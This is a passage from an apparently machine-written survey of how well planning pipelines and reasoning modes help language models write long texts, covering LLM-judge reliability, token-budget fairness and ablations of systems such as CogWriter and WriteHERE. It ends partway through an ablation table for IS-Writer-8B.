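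The votes are an imperfect standard because humor, timing and an author's reputation also attract them. Expert and lay readers can disagree about which text is better. The trained judge transferred poorly to five other sets of writing preferences, largely about edited machine-written drafts. It was close to chance on four and reached 67% on the fifth.

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench, in which language models judge research reports, surveys, fiction and other texts that average about 9,250 tokens. Across 32 combinations of model and prompt, agreement with human experts averaged only 56%, and the best combination reached 67%.

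| Test | Texts | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Short stories by people | 73% for the best off-the-shelf judge, 78% for the best trained judge |
| WritingBench | Responses from different models | 79% and 87% for two general models with criteria written for each request, 83% for the critic |
| LongJudgeBench, creative writing only | Creative texts of about 3,500 tokens on average | 58% on average, 64% for the best combination |
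| LongJudgeBench, all texts | Texts of about 9,250 tokens on average | 56% on average, 67% for the best combination |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues count the judge as wrong if it reports a difference where the experts saw a tie, if it refuses, or if the text is too long for it. The WritingBench pairs came from different models, which may have differed clearly in quality. A test of a scaffold usually compares two texts from the same backbone model, and choosing between those is probably harder.

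Agreement fell as texts got longer for research reports in their original document format and for scientific surveys, but not for creative writing. A reference answer raised average agreement from 55% to 82% when the judge had to check whether a long analysis reached the right answer. Rubrics raised it from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports but slightly lowered it on medical reviews. In HelloBench, the weighted checklist had a rank correlation of 0.32 with human scores (1 would be the same order and 0 no relation), compared with 0.08 for GPT-4o's direct scores from 0 to 10.

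A newer or stronger model is not necessarily a better judge of long texts. GPT-5.2 agreed with Chen and colleagues' experts less often than the older Qwen3-32B did with its thinking mode off, whatever extra information the judges received.

### Does reasoning make a better judge?

Fein and colleagues trained some of their judges to write out reasons before choosing, using explanations from GPT-4.1 as examples. Agreement fell to 72%. Larger versions did better with reasoning, up to 74%, but did not match the best judge without it. When Chen and colleagues switched on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, agreement on creative writing rose from 61% to 64%, but the average over all tasks fell from 58% to 53%.

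Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, tested this on full reviews. They built a dataset of 263,911 long stories with scores and comments on 14 aspects of creative writing, and trained three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters to produce such reviews. Models trained to write out their reasoning before the review matched the dataset's scores less closely than models trained without it. They also finished only 86% to 91% of their reviews, while the others finished nearly all. In 89% of the failed attempts, the model got stuck repeating itself in its reasoning.

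These failures come from small models trained on particular examples of reasoning, so they do not show that a large model's thinking mode makes it a worse critic. They do mean that researchers cannot assume a judge, or a model reviewing its own work, is reliable just because it explains its reasoning.

### What judge errors do to a test of scaffolds

Errors that are unrelated to the scaffold make a real gain look smaller. Suppose readers would prefer the scaffolded text in a share $w$ of pairs, and the judge agrees with them with probability $a$, whichever text is better. The judge will then prefer the scaffolded text in a share

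$$w' = a\,w + (1-a)(1-w).$$

With $w = 0.60$ and $a = 0.73$, the result is about 0.55, which is in the right direction and which a large enough test will detect. If readers had no preference, the judge would also split its choices evenly.

A judge's bias can favor scaffolded writing even when it is no better, because scaffolds change the features that the judge is biased toward. Outlines add headings and subtopics, and writing each section in a separate call makes the text longer. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good texts 60% of the time, a scaffold that only adds length will win 60% of its comparisons, and testing more pairs will make this false result look more certain. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing texts of similar length, using a judge from another model family and checking a sample with human readers. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) supplements GPT-4.1's verdicts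 on 200 real requests with human evaluations.

### The same token budget

A pipeline that writes a plan, a full draft, a critique and a full revision generates at least twice as many tokens as the finished text contains. Later calls must also reread the earlier material. With the same token budget, a single-pass model could write two or more complete drafts and submit the best one. If the pipeline can't do better than this, its gain over a single draft may come from the extra attempts and not from planning or review.

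Extra drafts can help a lot when a program can recognize success. He and colleagues found a failure rate of about half for texts of up to 50 sections. At that rate, if attempts were independent, four drafts would include at least one success 94% of the time ($1 - 0.5^4 = 0.94$). No model completed their longer texts, so extra drafts alone would probably not have helped there, and a scaffold that succeeded would have done something that sampling could not.

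For literary quality, the gain from choosing among several drafts depends on how well the selector judges them. Suppose quality is normally distributed across drafts with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the selector's scores have a correlation $\rho$ with quality. The chosen draft then beats an average one by about $1.03\,\rho\,\sigma$ with four drafts and $1.42\,\rho\,\sigma$ with eight.

An experiment by Fein and colleagues suggests that $\rho$ can be low. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their trained judge picked the best and the worst. Readers recruited online preferred the story it ranked best to the one it ranked worst only 56.4% of the time. The experiment did not include a pipeline, so it does not show whether planning or review would have used the same budget better.

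No published test appears to compare a complete writing pipeline with several single-pass drafts on the same token budget. *LongWriter*, for example, compares its pipeline with ordinary GPT-4o output and uses GPT-4o as the judge. A fair test would need one judge to select the best single-pass draft and a different judge, or human readers, to score it against the pipeline's output. Otherwise the single-pass draft would be selected to suit the judge that scores it.

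## Tests of complete plan, write and review pipelines

Most tests of writing scaffolds run a complete pipeline and compare the result with what the same model writes in a single pass. The purpose of these pipelines has changed as models have changed. In 2022 a model could not read a whole short story at once, so a pipeline had to keep track of the plot. By 2024 models could read entire books but stopped writing after about 2,000 words, so pipelines had to make them continue.

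### Stories from GPT-3

*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) used a pipeline based on OpenAI's GPT-3 to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. Given a short premise, GPT-3 wrote a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline. It then wrote the story in 256-token passages, four for each outline point. The prompt for each passage contained the relevant parts of the plan, a summary of recent events and the previous passage word for word.

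Re3 also revised its text in two ways. GPT-3 wrote several candidates for each passage, and two small models trained on human stories picked the one that best fitted the previous passage and the outline. An editing step then kept a list of facts about each character, such as age and occupation, and corrected passages that contradicted the list.

Re3 was compared with GPT-3 continuing the story from a "rolling window" of at most the last 768 tokens. Human readers found a coherent plot in 60.0% of the Re3 stories and 45.7% of the others, and judged 64.0% of the Re3 stories and 44.0% of the others faithful to the premise. They found 54.3% of the Re3 stories and 45.0% of the others interesting, but this difference was not statistically significant. Re3 may have been more faithful because the rolling window cut text from the beginning. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the premise dropped out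 of the prompt about a quarter of the way through the story. Models that can fit the whole story in their prompt no longer have this problem.

Re3's stories often left out parts of even their three-point outlines. To fix this, *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) expanded each outline point into two to five events, and each of those into smaller ones. It also trained a small model to raise the probability of words that fit the current event. This directly affects the choice of tokens, so *DOC* does more than prompt the language model and check its output. *DOC* dropped Re3's editing step, which was slow and had not significantly affected story quality.

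DOC and Re3 both used OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model, in this comparison. Annotators judged 67.6% of DOC's passages coherent and 60.1% interesting, compared with 45.1% and 39.4% of Re3's. When Yang and colleagues removed either the detailed outline or the small controlling model, the passages followed the main outline less closely. That test covered only ten stories, so the effects on coherence and interest were too uncertain to interpret. Even the full system included only 58.5% of the smallest planned events in or next to the passage where they belonged. Mistakes in the outline also spread into the story, as mistakes in a faulty plan do in the worked model of planning.

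### AgentWrite and its word budgets

AgentWrite, the pipeline from *LongWriter*, uses two prompts. With the first, the model splits the request into paragraphs and gives each a main point and a target of 200 to 1,000 words. The second is repeated for each paragraph. It contains the original request, the whole plan and all the text so far, and the model writes only the next paragraph.

With this pipeline, GPT-4o's longest texts grew from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. On LongBench-Write, which averages scores for length and quality, GPT-4o rose from 78.6 to 89.1. The whole gain came from length:

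| Requests | Length score, single pass | Length score, AgentWrite | Quality score, single pass | Quality score, AgentWrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 65.3 | 86.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 words | 65.5 | 77.3 | 93.0 | 90.2 |
| 4,000 words or more | 5.6 | 86.8 | 85.3 | 87.5 |

For requests under 2,000 words, the researchers kept the single-pass text because GPT-4o could already reach those lengths. The pipeline's texts scored about 5% higher on breadth and depth and about 2% lower on coherence and clarity. They sometimes restated earlier paragraphs or included summaries partway through. Although GPT-4o was judging its own writing, the scores give no sign that planning improved its writing at lengths it could already manage.

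The researchers also tried writing all the paragraphs in parallel, so that each call had the shared plan but not the text of the other paragraphs. Length improved slightly, but the quality score fell from 91.6 to 88.9. Coherence fell the most, by about 6%.

### CogWriter step by step

Wan and colleagues designed CogWriter for texts with many placed requirements, such as Sophia's diary. It has six steps:

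1. **Initial plan.** The model receives all the requirements and writes a plan with one entry per unit, for example one for each of the 52 weeks.
2. **Plan revision.** The model compares the plan with the requirements and corrects it.
3. **Format repair.** A further check fixes errors in the plan's syntax.
4. **Local plan adjustment.** For each week, a separate call checks that week's entry against the requirements again.
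5. **Writing.** Separate calls write the units in parallel, each from its own entry.
6. **Length revision.** The model expands or shortens each unit to reach its target, which is 200 words for a diary week and 150 for a floor of a skyscraper.

The same model performs every step, although Wan and colleagues call it a "planning agent" in the first three and a set of "generation agents" in the others. Each writing call runs without the text produced by the others, which somewhat reduced coherence in AgentWrite. LongGenBench would not detect such a loss, because it checks whether events appear in the right places, not whether the text for one week contradicts the text for another.

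Wan and colleagues tested the pipeline on the 400 tasks of LongGenBench's short version. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, including an ablation, which is a test that removes one part of a system at a time:

| Version | Units completed | One-off events | Ranges | Recurring events | Average accuracy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 97% | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 8,940 |
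| Chain-of-thought | 93% | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 10,137 |
| Self-Refine | 84% | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 8,154 |
| CogWriter | 100% | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 12,484 |
| CogWriter without plan revision | 99% | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 12,472 |
| CogWriter without local adjustment | 100% | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 12,341 |
| CogWriter without length revision | 100% | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 11,549 |

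CogWriter raised the average, which weights the three kinds of event equally, by 0.16 with GPT-4o mini and by 0.17 to 0.27 with three other models. GPT-4o mini already wrote 97% of the units on its own, so very little of its gain came from finishing the text. Most of it came from putting more events in the right places.

CogWriter still missed more than two-thirds of the recurring events. Ordinary code could reliably work out the right weeks, but CogWriter leaves this to the model, which also does the checking. Plan revision didn't help with these events, and almost all of its benefit was for ranges, where accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.61. Local adjustment improved all three kinds of event and helped more than any other step in the ablation.

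Length revision added about 900 words per text and hardly changed accuracy. CogWriter's texts still averaged 12,484 words, below the average minimum of 12,700 across the four scenarios (10,400 each for diaries and menus, 15,000 each for buildings and cities).

CogWriter used about 2.8 times as many output tokens as the baselines and about ten times as many tokens in total. The difference arises partly because the single-pass texts were too short, since a model that doesn't write the whole year uses few tokens. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B, CogWriter took about half as long as a single pass because its writing calls run in parallel.

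CogWriter with GPT-4o mini scored 0.55, compared with 0.47 for a single pass of GPT-4o, and it cost less because GPT-4o was then nearly 17 times as expensive per token. But CogWriter generated 2.8 times as much output as a single pass of GPT-4o mini, enough for almost three single-pass drafts, and Wan and colleagues did not test what the best of three would score.

### A thirteen-step story plan

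A plan for a story has to supply the events, not just place them as CogWriter's plans do. *Plan Before You Write* (Lewenberg, Sheftel and Karov, Google Research, 2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a fixed sequence of 13 steps based on a classic account of dramatic structure. The model decides what the main character wants, then plans conflicts, a plot twist, a climax and the events leading up to it. In some steps it criticizes the plan, for example by looking for improbable events in the twist. It writes the story only in the last step.

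The researchers compared this long plan with a shorter one and with no plan, on 50 story requests. A language model scored each story by answering 42 yes-or-no questions about it. Stories without a plan scored 21.6%, those with the short plan 38.2% and those with the long plan 54.0%.

These scores favor the planned stories because Lewenberg and colleagues based the questions on the same theory of dramatic structure as the plan. If the plan calls for a climax linked to the theme, the story will do well on a question about that link. They also kept the questions that best separated human stories from unplanned stories by a language model.

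A small test with people is therefore more informative. Thirteen raters made 35 comparisons between a planned and an unplanned story. They preferred the planned story in 24 and the unplanned one in 8, and found the planned story more interesting in 28 and the unplanned one in 5. The preference is clear, although the same rater often gave several judgments. Raters also found some of the stories less plausible, despite the steps that looked for improbable events.

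### WriteHERE, which plans as it writes

All the pipelines described so far finish the main plan before they write. But a novelist may discover in chapter three that the plot needs a new character. *Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents WriteHERE, a system that can adjust its plan to fit what it has already written.

WriteHERE divides the work into three types of task. Retrieval tasks look up information, reasoning tasks make decisions such as who committed the crime, and composition tasks produce text. The system begins with a single composition task, the whole request, and keeps the tasks in a graph that records which ones depend on which. It then repeats this cycle:

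1. Find the tasks that are ready, meaning that everything they depend on is done.
2. Take the ready task closest to the original request.
3. If the task is small enough, carry it out. If not, ask the model to split it into smaller tasks and give each one a type.
4. Update the graph, and stop when no unfinished tasks remain.

The system therefore splits chapter three into scenes only when it reaches that chapter, by which point the results of earlier tasks are available. To keep the process focused, a series of searches must end with a reasoning task that summarizes the findings, and when the model splits a composition task, the last subtask must also be a composition task.

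Xiong and colleagues tested the system on story requests with a target of 2,000 words. The alternatives were a single pass and Agents' Room, an earlier pipeline with four planning agents and five writing agents for fixed parts of a story. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the stories in pairs, voting seven times in each order. A statistical model then turned the wins, losses and ties into a strength $\pi$ for each method, for which

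$$\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}.$$

| Method | Strength with GPT-4o | Strength with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Agents' Room | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| WriteHERE | 2.14 | 2.85 |
| WriteHERE, whole plan made in one step | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| WriteHERE, no task types | 0.72 | 0.51 |

Read this way, WriteHERE with GPT-4o beat a single pass about eight times as often as it lost, and Agents' Room won about two and a half times as often as it lost. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the single-pass story almost never won. Judges' preference for longer stories might contribute to this gap if the single-pass stories fell further short of the target length.

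The version without task types did worse than Agents' Room, which follows a fixed plan. So the model needed guidance on what kinds of smaller task a task should lead to, as well as the ability to split tasks repeatedly as it wrote. The version that planned everything before writing did better than Agents' Room but clearly worse than the full system.

WriteHERE's advantage over Agents' Room grew with length. Xiong and colleagues chose 60 requests suitable for long stories and asked for 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 words. At 2,000 words the two methods were about equal on more than half the requests, and at 8,000 WriteHERE had its largest lead. This part of the test left out single-pass writing, which could not reach 4,000 words, so the trend doesn't show how much either scaffold improves on a single pass.

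The researchers also had WriteHERE write 100 reports from web searches, which OpenAI's o1-preview scored from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o, removing the recursive planning but keeping the same search agent lowered the depth score from 4.79 to 3.74 and the breadth score from 4.86 to 4.18. Relevance barely changed, from 4.93 to 4.83. STORM, an earlier pipeline that drafts articles from a fixed outline, scored 4.30 for depth and 4.58 for breadth.

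WriteHERE's 0.19-point lead over STORM on novelty means less than the larger differences, because another judge scored two releases of STORM's own code 0.30 points apart on novelty when the researchers ran both on GPT-4o. No people rated the stories or reports in any of these comparisons.

### A newer backbone model

Most of these results come from models that are now far behind the strongest. In *GEIS*, Zhang, Hu and Ou (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write articles on 20 Wikipedia topics, including the Great Wall of China and Taylor Swift. Their pipeline restates the request, plans the sections, drafts the article, audits it and revises weak parts. Qwen 3.5 Plus, a model from a different company, scored the articles out of 100. The pipeline's articles averaged 82.1, compared with 74.1 for articles GPT-5.4 wrote without its instructions.

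Of the 8.0 points, 3.2 were for content, 2.6 for structure and 2.2 for visuals. The result shows that a 2026 model can still produce a better article with a complete system around it. But the pipeline could also search the web for evidence, find images and draw diagrams, so it is unclear whether planning and auditing helped or the model just had more material.

Zhang and colleagues then used the judge's reports to add eight rules to the writing instructions, such as a minimum number of sources and a required conclusion, and had the system write all 20 articles again. The average score rose from 82.90 to 86.95 on a scale for structure and content only. This second test is weaker because the rules came from complaints about articles on the same 20 topics, and the same judge model scored the new articles.

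Seventeen articles improved and three got worse. Those three had the highest scores before the change (87, 86 and 86), while the two lowest-scoring articles, both at 79, gained 9 and 11 points. Uniform rules may help thin articles and damage good ones, just as review harms good drafts in the worked model of self-review. Chance could also produce this pattern, because an article that scored well partly by luck will tend to score lower when the system writes it again.

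### Seven methods on one model

The pipelines in these papers are hard to compare because each paper used its own tasks, judges and backbone models. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, August 2026) compared seven methods on a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Three were simple methods (a single pass, chain-of-thought and Self-Refine). The other four were CogWriter, Dome (which plans in five acts), StoryWriter (which plans a network of events) and SuperWriter (which plans a list of paragraphs with strict word counts).

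Each method worked on single chapters, groups of chapters and whole books. The judge scored the outlines and then scored the finished texts on two scales for writing quality. HANNA has six criteria for stories, such as coherence and surprise, and WriteJudge has six for writing in general, such as clarity and tone.

| Method | Outline, 1 to 5 | HANNA, 0 to 10 | WriteJudge, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
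| Single pass | 2.76 | 6.07 | 6.70 |
| Chain-of-thought | 2.95 | 5.93 | 6.17 |
| Self-Refine | 3.03 | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| CogWriter | 3.65 | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| Dome | 3.59 | 5.57 | 6.08 |
| StoryWriter | 3.55 | 5.74 | 6.19 |
| SuperWriter | 4.36 | 6.50 | 6.61 |

The four structured methods made better outlines, but most did not write better texts. Writing in a single pass scored highest on WriteJudge, with 6.70 against 6.61 for SuperWriter, and second highest on HANNA. CogWriter, Dome and StoryWriter scored below a single pass on both scales.

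This is the only one of these tests in which a single pass does about as well as several complete pipelines, but it also has the weakest design. Each combination of method and text size has only three texts, so every writing score in the table is an average over nine texts. If the texts were independent, the difference of 0.43 between SuperWriter and a single pass on HANNA would have a standard error of about 0.6. The data are therefore consistent with no difference, and Song describes all the rankings as directional.

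DeepSeek-V4-Flash also judged its own texts. It may have been biased toward its default style, which would favor the single pass.

The pipelines were also incomplete. Song's version of CogWriter ran without the requirements that plan revision and local adjustment are supposed to check, and those two steps mattered most in the original ablation. SuperWriter ran without its refinement phase, and StoryWriter without its writing agent.

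The task may have mattered most. The model outlined an existing text and wrote a new long text from that outline, rather than working from a request. The original already had a plot and an order of events, so planning had less to add. The students Kellogg studied likewise gained nothing from outlining when they already had the organization of their text. CogWriter is designed to fit dozens of requirements into a text, and this task had none.

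Even the result for outlines is uncertain. The three simple methods do not produce an outline as a separate step, so it is unclear what the judge was scoring. An appendix reports another set of outline scores from about 89 cases, on a scale of 1 to 10. In that set, CogWriter scored below a single pass at every text size (6.2 against 6.7 for single chapters), and SuperWriter scored only 0.3 to 0.4 points above a single pass.

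SuperWriter's lead on HANNA came from the shorter texts. It scored 6.83 on single chapters, against 5.72 for a single pass, but 5.89 on whole books, against 6.22 for a single pass. Its chapters were also nearly three times as long as those from a single pass, so a judge that favors length could explain part of its lead there. Xiong and colleagues found the opposite trend for WriteHERE, whose advantage over another pipeline grew with length. With three texts per cell, SuperWriter's results are not strong evidence against that trend.

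### Separating the steps of a pipeline

Comparing a pipeline with a single pass can show that the whole pipeline improves a particular score for a particular model, which is often what a developer needs to know. For example, AgentWrite makes GPT-4o write longer texts, and CogWriter puts more events in the right places.

Identifying the useful step is harder because the value of one step can depend on the others. Let $S(a,b)$ be the score of a pipeline, where $a$ is 1 if it includes step A and 0 if not, and $b$ does the same for step B. An ablation of step A measures

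$$S(1,1) - S(0,1),$$

which is the value of A when B is already there. A developer who wants to add only step A to a simple prompt needs a different number,

$$S(1,0) - S(0,0).$$

Removing plan revision from CogWriter lowered its score by 0.05, and removing local adjustment lowered it by 0.10. Together these losses nearly equal the pipeline's whole gain of 0.16 over a single pass. If the two steps did not affect each other, the losses would add up. CogWriter without either step would then score 0.40, about the same as a single pass, and the initial plan and the separate writing calls would have contributed almost nothing.

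But both steps compare the plan with the requirements. If one catches what the other misses, the drop from removing both may be larger than 0.15. The drop may be smaller if local adjustment works well only on a plan that is already nearly right. In the ablation, Wan and colleagues tested four of the eight possible combinations of the three optional steps, none with two steps missing.

Pipelines also have advantages unrelated to the order of their steps. Re3 used two extra models trained on human stories, and GEIS used web pages and images. Nearly all pipelines used more tokens than a single pass. An ablation leaves most of these advantages in place, so it can't show how much they contribute to the gain.

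Some of the gain attributed to planning in these studies may come from instructions that people wrote into the prompts. Google's thirteen prompts include the advice that a story needs a believable conflict and a climax, and AgentWrite's prompt specifies how long each paragraph should be. In the RefineBench tests, models improved greatly just from receiving the list of criteria. None of these studies included a comparison with a single pass given the same advice in one long prompt.

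## Tests of reasoning before writing

A model with a thinking mode can answer the same request with its private reasoning on or off. Comparing the two texts tests planning more cleanly than comparing a pipeline with a single pass, because the model gets no extra advice, web pages or word targets. The main difference is the planning and checking the model does before it starts the text. However, the model can use thousands more tokens when reasoning is on.

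### How researchers turn reasoning off

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains how the reasoning switch works in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The Qwen team first trained the models to reason, then trained them on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, marked by a flag in the request. A developer can also turn reasoning off by starting the model's answer with an empty reasoning block, so that the model goes straight to the text.

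The two modes therefore use the same model but learned from different examples. The team used the model itself to generate the reasoning examples and chose the non-reasoning examples separately to cover tasks such as creative writing, so a difference between the modes may partly come from the training examples rather than from reasoning itself. Turning thinking off may also not stop it completely. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that models still produced words typical of reflection with thinking turned off.

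Many studies instead compare two related models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They share a base model, but R1 had extra training in reasoning, which may also have changed its style.

### Small gains in writing, large gains in mathematics

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, ran three pairs of this kind on two writing benchmarks, WritingBench and HelloBench, and on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH 500 and the harder AIME 25. Each cell gives the score without reasoning, the score with it and the relative change:

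| Models | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH 500 | AIME 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 → 79.1 (+1.2%) | 79.8 → 80.4 (+0.7%) | 88.2 → 97.5 (+10.5%) | 24.6 → 73.9 (+200.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 → 71.8 (+0.8%) | 71.9 → 72.2 (+0.4%) | 86.8 → 96.4 (+11.1%) | 20.9 → 67.3 (+221.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and R1 | 78.8 → 79.0 (+0.3%) | 77.4 → 78.0 (+0.7%) | 92.2 → 98.8 (+7.2%) | 43.9 → 87.5 (+99.3%) |

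Relative changes look larger when the starting score is low. Qwen3-30B-A3B's 200% gain on AIME 25 was a rise of 49 points, which tripled its score. The contrast with writing remains when gains are measured as a share of the points the model was missing without reasoning. With reasoning, it gained 65% of those points on AIME 25 and 79% on MATH 500, but only 4% on WritingBench. Its writing score of 78 left room to improve, unless the judge rarely gives any text a score close to 100.

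Only the Qwen3-8B row compares one model in two modes. The Qwen3-30B-A3B row compares two separately trained versions, and the DeepSeek pair consists of two different models. Qwen3-8B gained 0.6 points on WritingBench and 0.3 on HelloBench, and both gains are small enough to be chance.

A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, gained more from reasoning. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, reasoning raised its score from 80.4 to 84.6 on a creative writing benchmark and from 7.70 to 8.03 out of 10 on WritingBench, relative gains of 5.2% and 4.3%. The gains on WritingBench rise with size across the three Qwen3 models, from 0.8% to 1.2% to 4.3%. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the results come from two separate tests and the middle model is a pair of models. The Qwen team also used slightly different sampling settings with and without reasoning.

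### What models do while they reason

To find out why reasoning helped so little with writing, Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared the reasoning that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models produced for WritingBench and for MATH 500. They looked for five patterns:

- Subgoal setting splits the task into smaller parts.
- Verification checks a result, for example whether a story is in the first person and under 500 words.
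- Backtracking means noticing an error and changing course, as when a model realizes that it has ignored half the request and must rewrite the ending.
- Backward chaining works from the desired result to the steps that lead there.
- Summarization records what is done and what remains.

Verification and backtracking often helped the models reach the right answer on the mathematics problems. On writing tasks, the models mostly set subgoals and hardly ever verified or backtracked. In Flower and Hayes's terms, they planned but reviewed little.

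Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, identified each pattern in the reasoning and judged whether it had helped, using the correct answer for mathematics and a scoring rubric for writing. Its judgments are opinions about finished reasoning, because nobody removed a pattern and measured the effect.

The analysis shows that little checking and small gains occur together, but it does not show that one causes the other. Mathematics and writing differ in many other ways. For example, a mathematics problem has a right answer to check against while a poem mostly does not, which may explain both why models check less when writing and why they gain less. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that checking should still help with faults such as repetition, wrong facts and missing elements. They later trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reflection and revision and its WritingBench score rose, but the training may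 also have changed its writing in other ways.

### Whether readers prefer the result

All the writing scores above come from automatic judges. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used human readers. Seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments read 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model wrote each story. Both stories in a pair had the same premise, but only one came from a model trained to reason. An ensemble of LLM judges also scored every story.

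| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge favored it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with automatic reasoning effort, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

None of the readers' preferences differed significantly from an even split. The margins of error were wide (27% to 58% for DeepSeek-R1), so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. Readers also disagreed with one another almost as much as if they had chosen at random. One picked the reasoning model in 37% of pairs and another in 80%.

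GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in much more than reasoning, so the DeepSeek pair is the closer test. Comparing the two GPT-5 settings is more direct, because the model is the same. At high effort, GPT-5 produced about 11,600 reasoning tokens before each story, compared with 7,800 at the other setting. Its share of the votes rose by 2.9 points, a difference too small for the study to detect.

The researchers had tuned the judge to match human ratings of earlier stories, and its scores correlated with those ratings at 0.64. On the new stories, it gave DeepSeek-R1 an average lead of only 0.21 on a five-point scale, but the lead was so consistent that R1 won 95% of its pairs. The judge's preference partly followed sentence length. If the judges behind WritingBench and HelloBench have a similar bias, even the small gains on those benchmarks may be overstated.

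GPT-4o showed a similar bias in an earlier study of very short texts. Morain and Ventura (2025), in *Is Prompt Engineering the Creativity Knob for Large Language Models?*, compared four ways of getting jokes, poems, six-word stories and stories of under 1,000 characters:

- a basic prompt
- a prompt that a person had refined, which cast the model as a prizewinning author
- a prompt that a program had optimized over 100 rounds
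- the basic prompt given to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers

GPT-4o wrote the texts for the first three. For every text in the survey, GPT-4o also picked the best of ten candidates.

In 189 survey responses, readers gave the four methods nearly the same average rating, from 3.24 for R1 to 3.33 for the refined prompt on a five-point scale. When they ranked the texts, the basic prompt came first with 2.74 out of 4, R1 scored 2.58 and the optimized prompt came last with 2.15. The basic prompt's lead over R1 was not significant. GPT-4o rated R1's texts 0.84 points higher than the readers did, and the basic prompt's texts 0.19 points higher.

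R1's texts were the most varied of the four sets, which a writer looking for ideas might value. But the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from the other differences between R1 and GPT-4o, and a six-word story leaves very little to plan.

### Long texts

Planning should matter more for longer texts. *IS-CoT* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on requests for texts of 500 to 32,000 words. It reports a sharp drop in performance beyond about 2,000 words, but most of the drop was in length scores. Average quality scores fell by only about 6 points out of 100 over the whole range, while average length scores fell to 15 at 8,000 words and stayed below 10 at 16,000 and 32,000. A text a third of the requested length or shorter scores zero for length.

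DeepSeek-R1 did best on both measures. Results from the same paper on LongBench-Write show where it had an advantage over DeepSeek-V3:

| Requested words | Length score, V3 | Length score, R1 | Quality score, V3 | Quality score, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 90.7 | 81.3 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 88.6 | 88.0 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 35.6 | 81.3 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| 4,000 to 20,000 | 17.2 | 54.6 | 82.7 | 87.0 |

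For texts under 2,000 words, R1 wrote no better than V3 and was worse at meeting the shortest length requests. Above 2,000 words, it came much closer than V3 to the requested length and wrote somewhat better. This fits the prediction that planning helps most where a single pass fails. AgentWrite's paragraph plans similarly helped GPT-4o with length but hardly changed the quality of its writing.

Sun and colleagues also found that the reasoning versions scored higher than the ordinary ones in three pairs of smaller models. The average gain was 14.6 points in the Llama family and 9.2 in the GLM family. These gains are much larger than those in R2-Write, probably in part because length counts for half the score on LongBench-Write. The models in the Llama and GLM pairs were again trained separately.

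Even with reasoning, the scores fell as the requested length grew. Sun and colleagues argue that a model makes its plan once, at the start, and that the plan guides the text less and less as the text grows. Their remedy, also named IS-CoT, alternates reasoning with writing inside one output:

1. The model writes a global plan that divides the text into sections and gives each a number of words.
2. It writes a local plan for the next section.
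3. It writes the section.
4. It writes a reflection that compares the length so far with the target, checks the section for coherence and adjusts the plan for what follows.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the text is complete. In one story, the model noted in its reflection that it had written 120 of 800 words. The model has all the earlier text in its context, unlike in CogWriter's parallel calls. But its reflections change only later sections, so they are closer to progress monitoring than to self-review.

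The researchers trained a model to do this instead of prompting for it. Two larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, wrote texts in the alternating format. A program checked the length after every reflection and made the model plan another section if the text was too short. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on the roughly 5,000 texts that passed length and quality checks to make IS-Writer-8B.

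IS-Writer-8B averaged 88.25 on LongBench-Write, ahead of Qwen3-235B (87.15) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (85.17), the two models that wrote its examples. Its lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 came from its higher length score (88.3 against 80.2), while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher on quality (90.1 against 88.2). Both models scored 8.60 on WritingBench.

Sun and colleagues also tested versions of IS-Writer-8B with parts of the cycle removed. The scores below are the average of length and quality:

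| Version | Under 500 words | 500 to 2,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 4,000 to 20,000 | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before the training | 86.4 | 89.3 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 83.5 |
| Global plan only | 83.3 | 85.5 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 84.1 |
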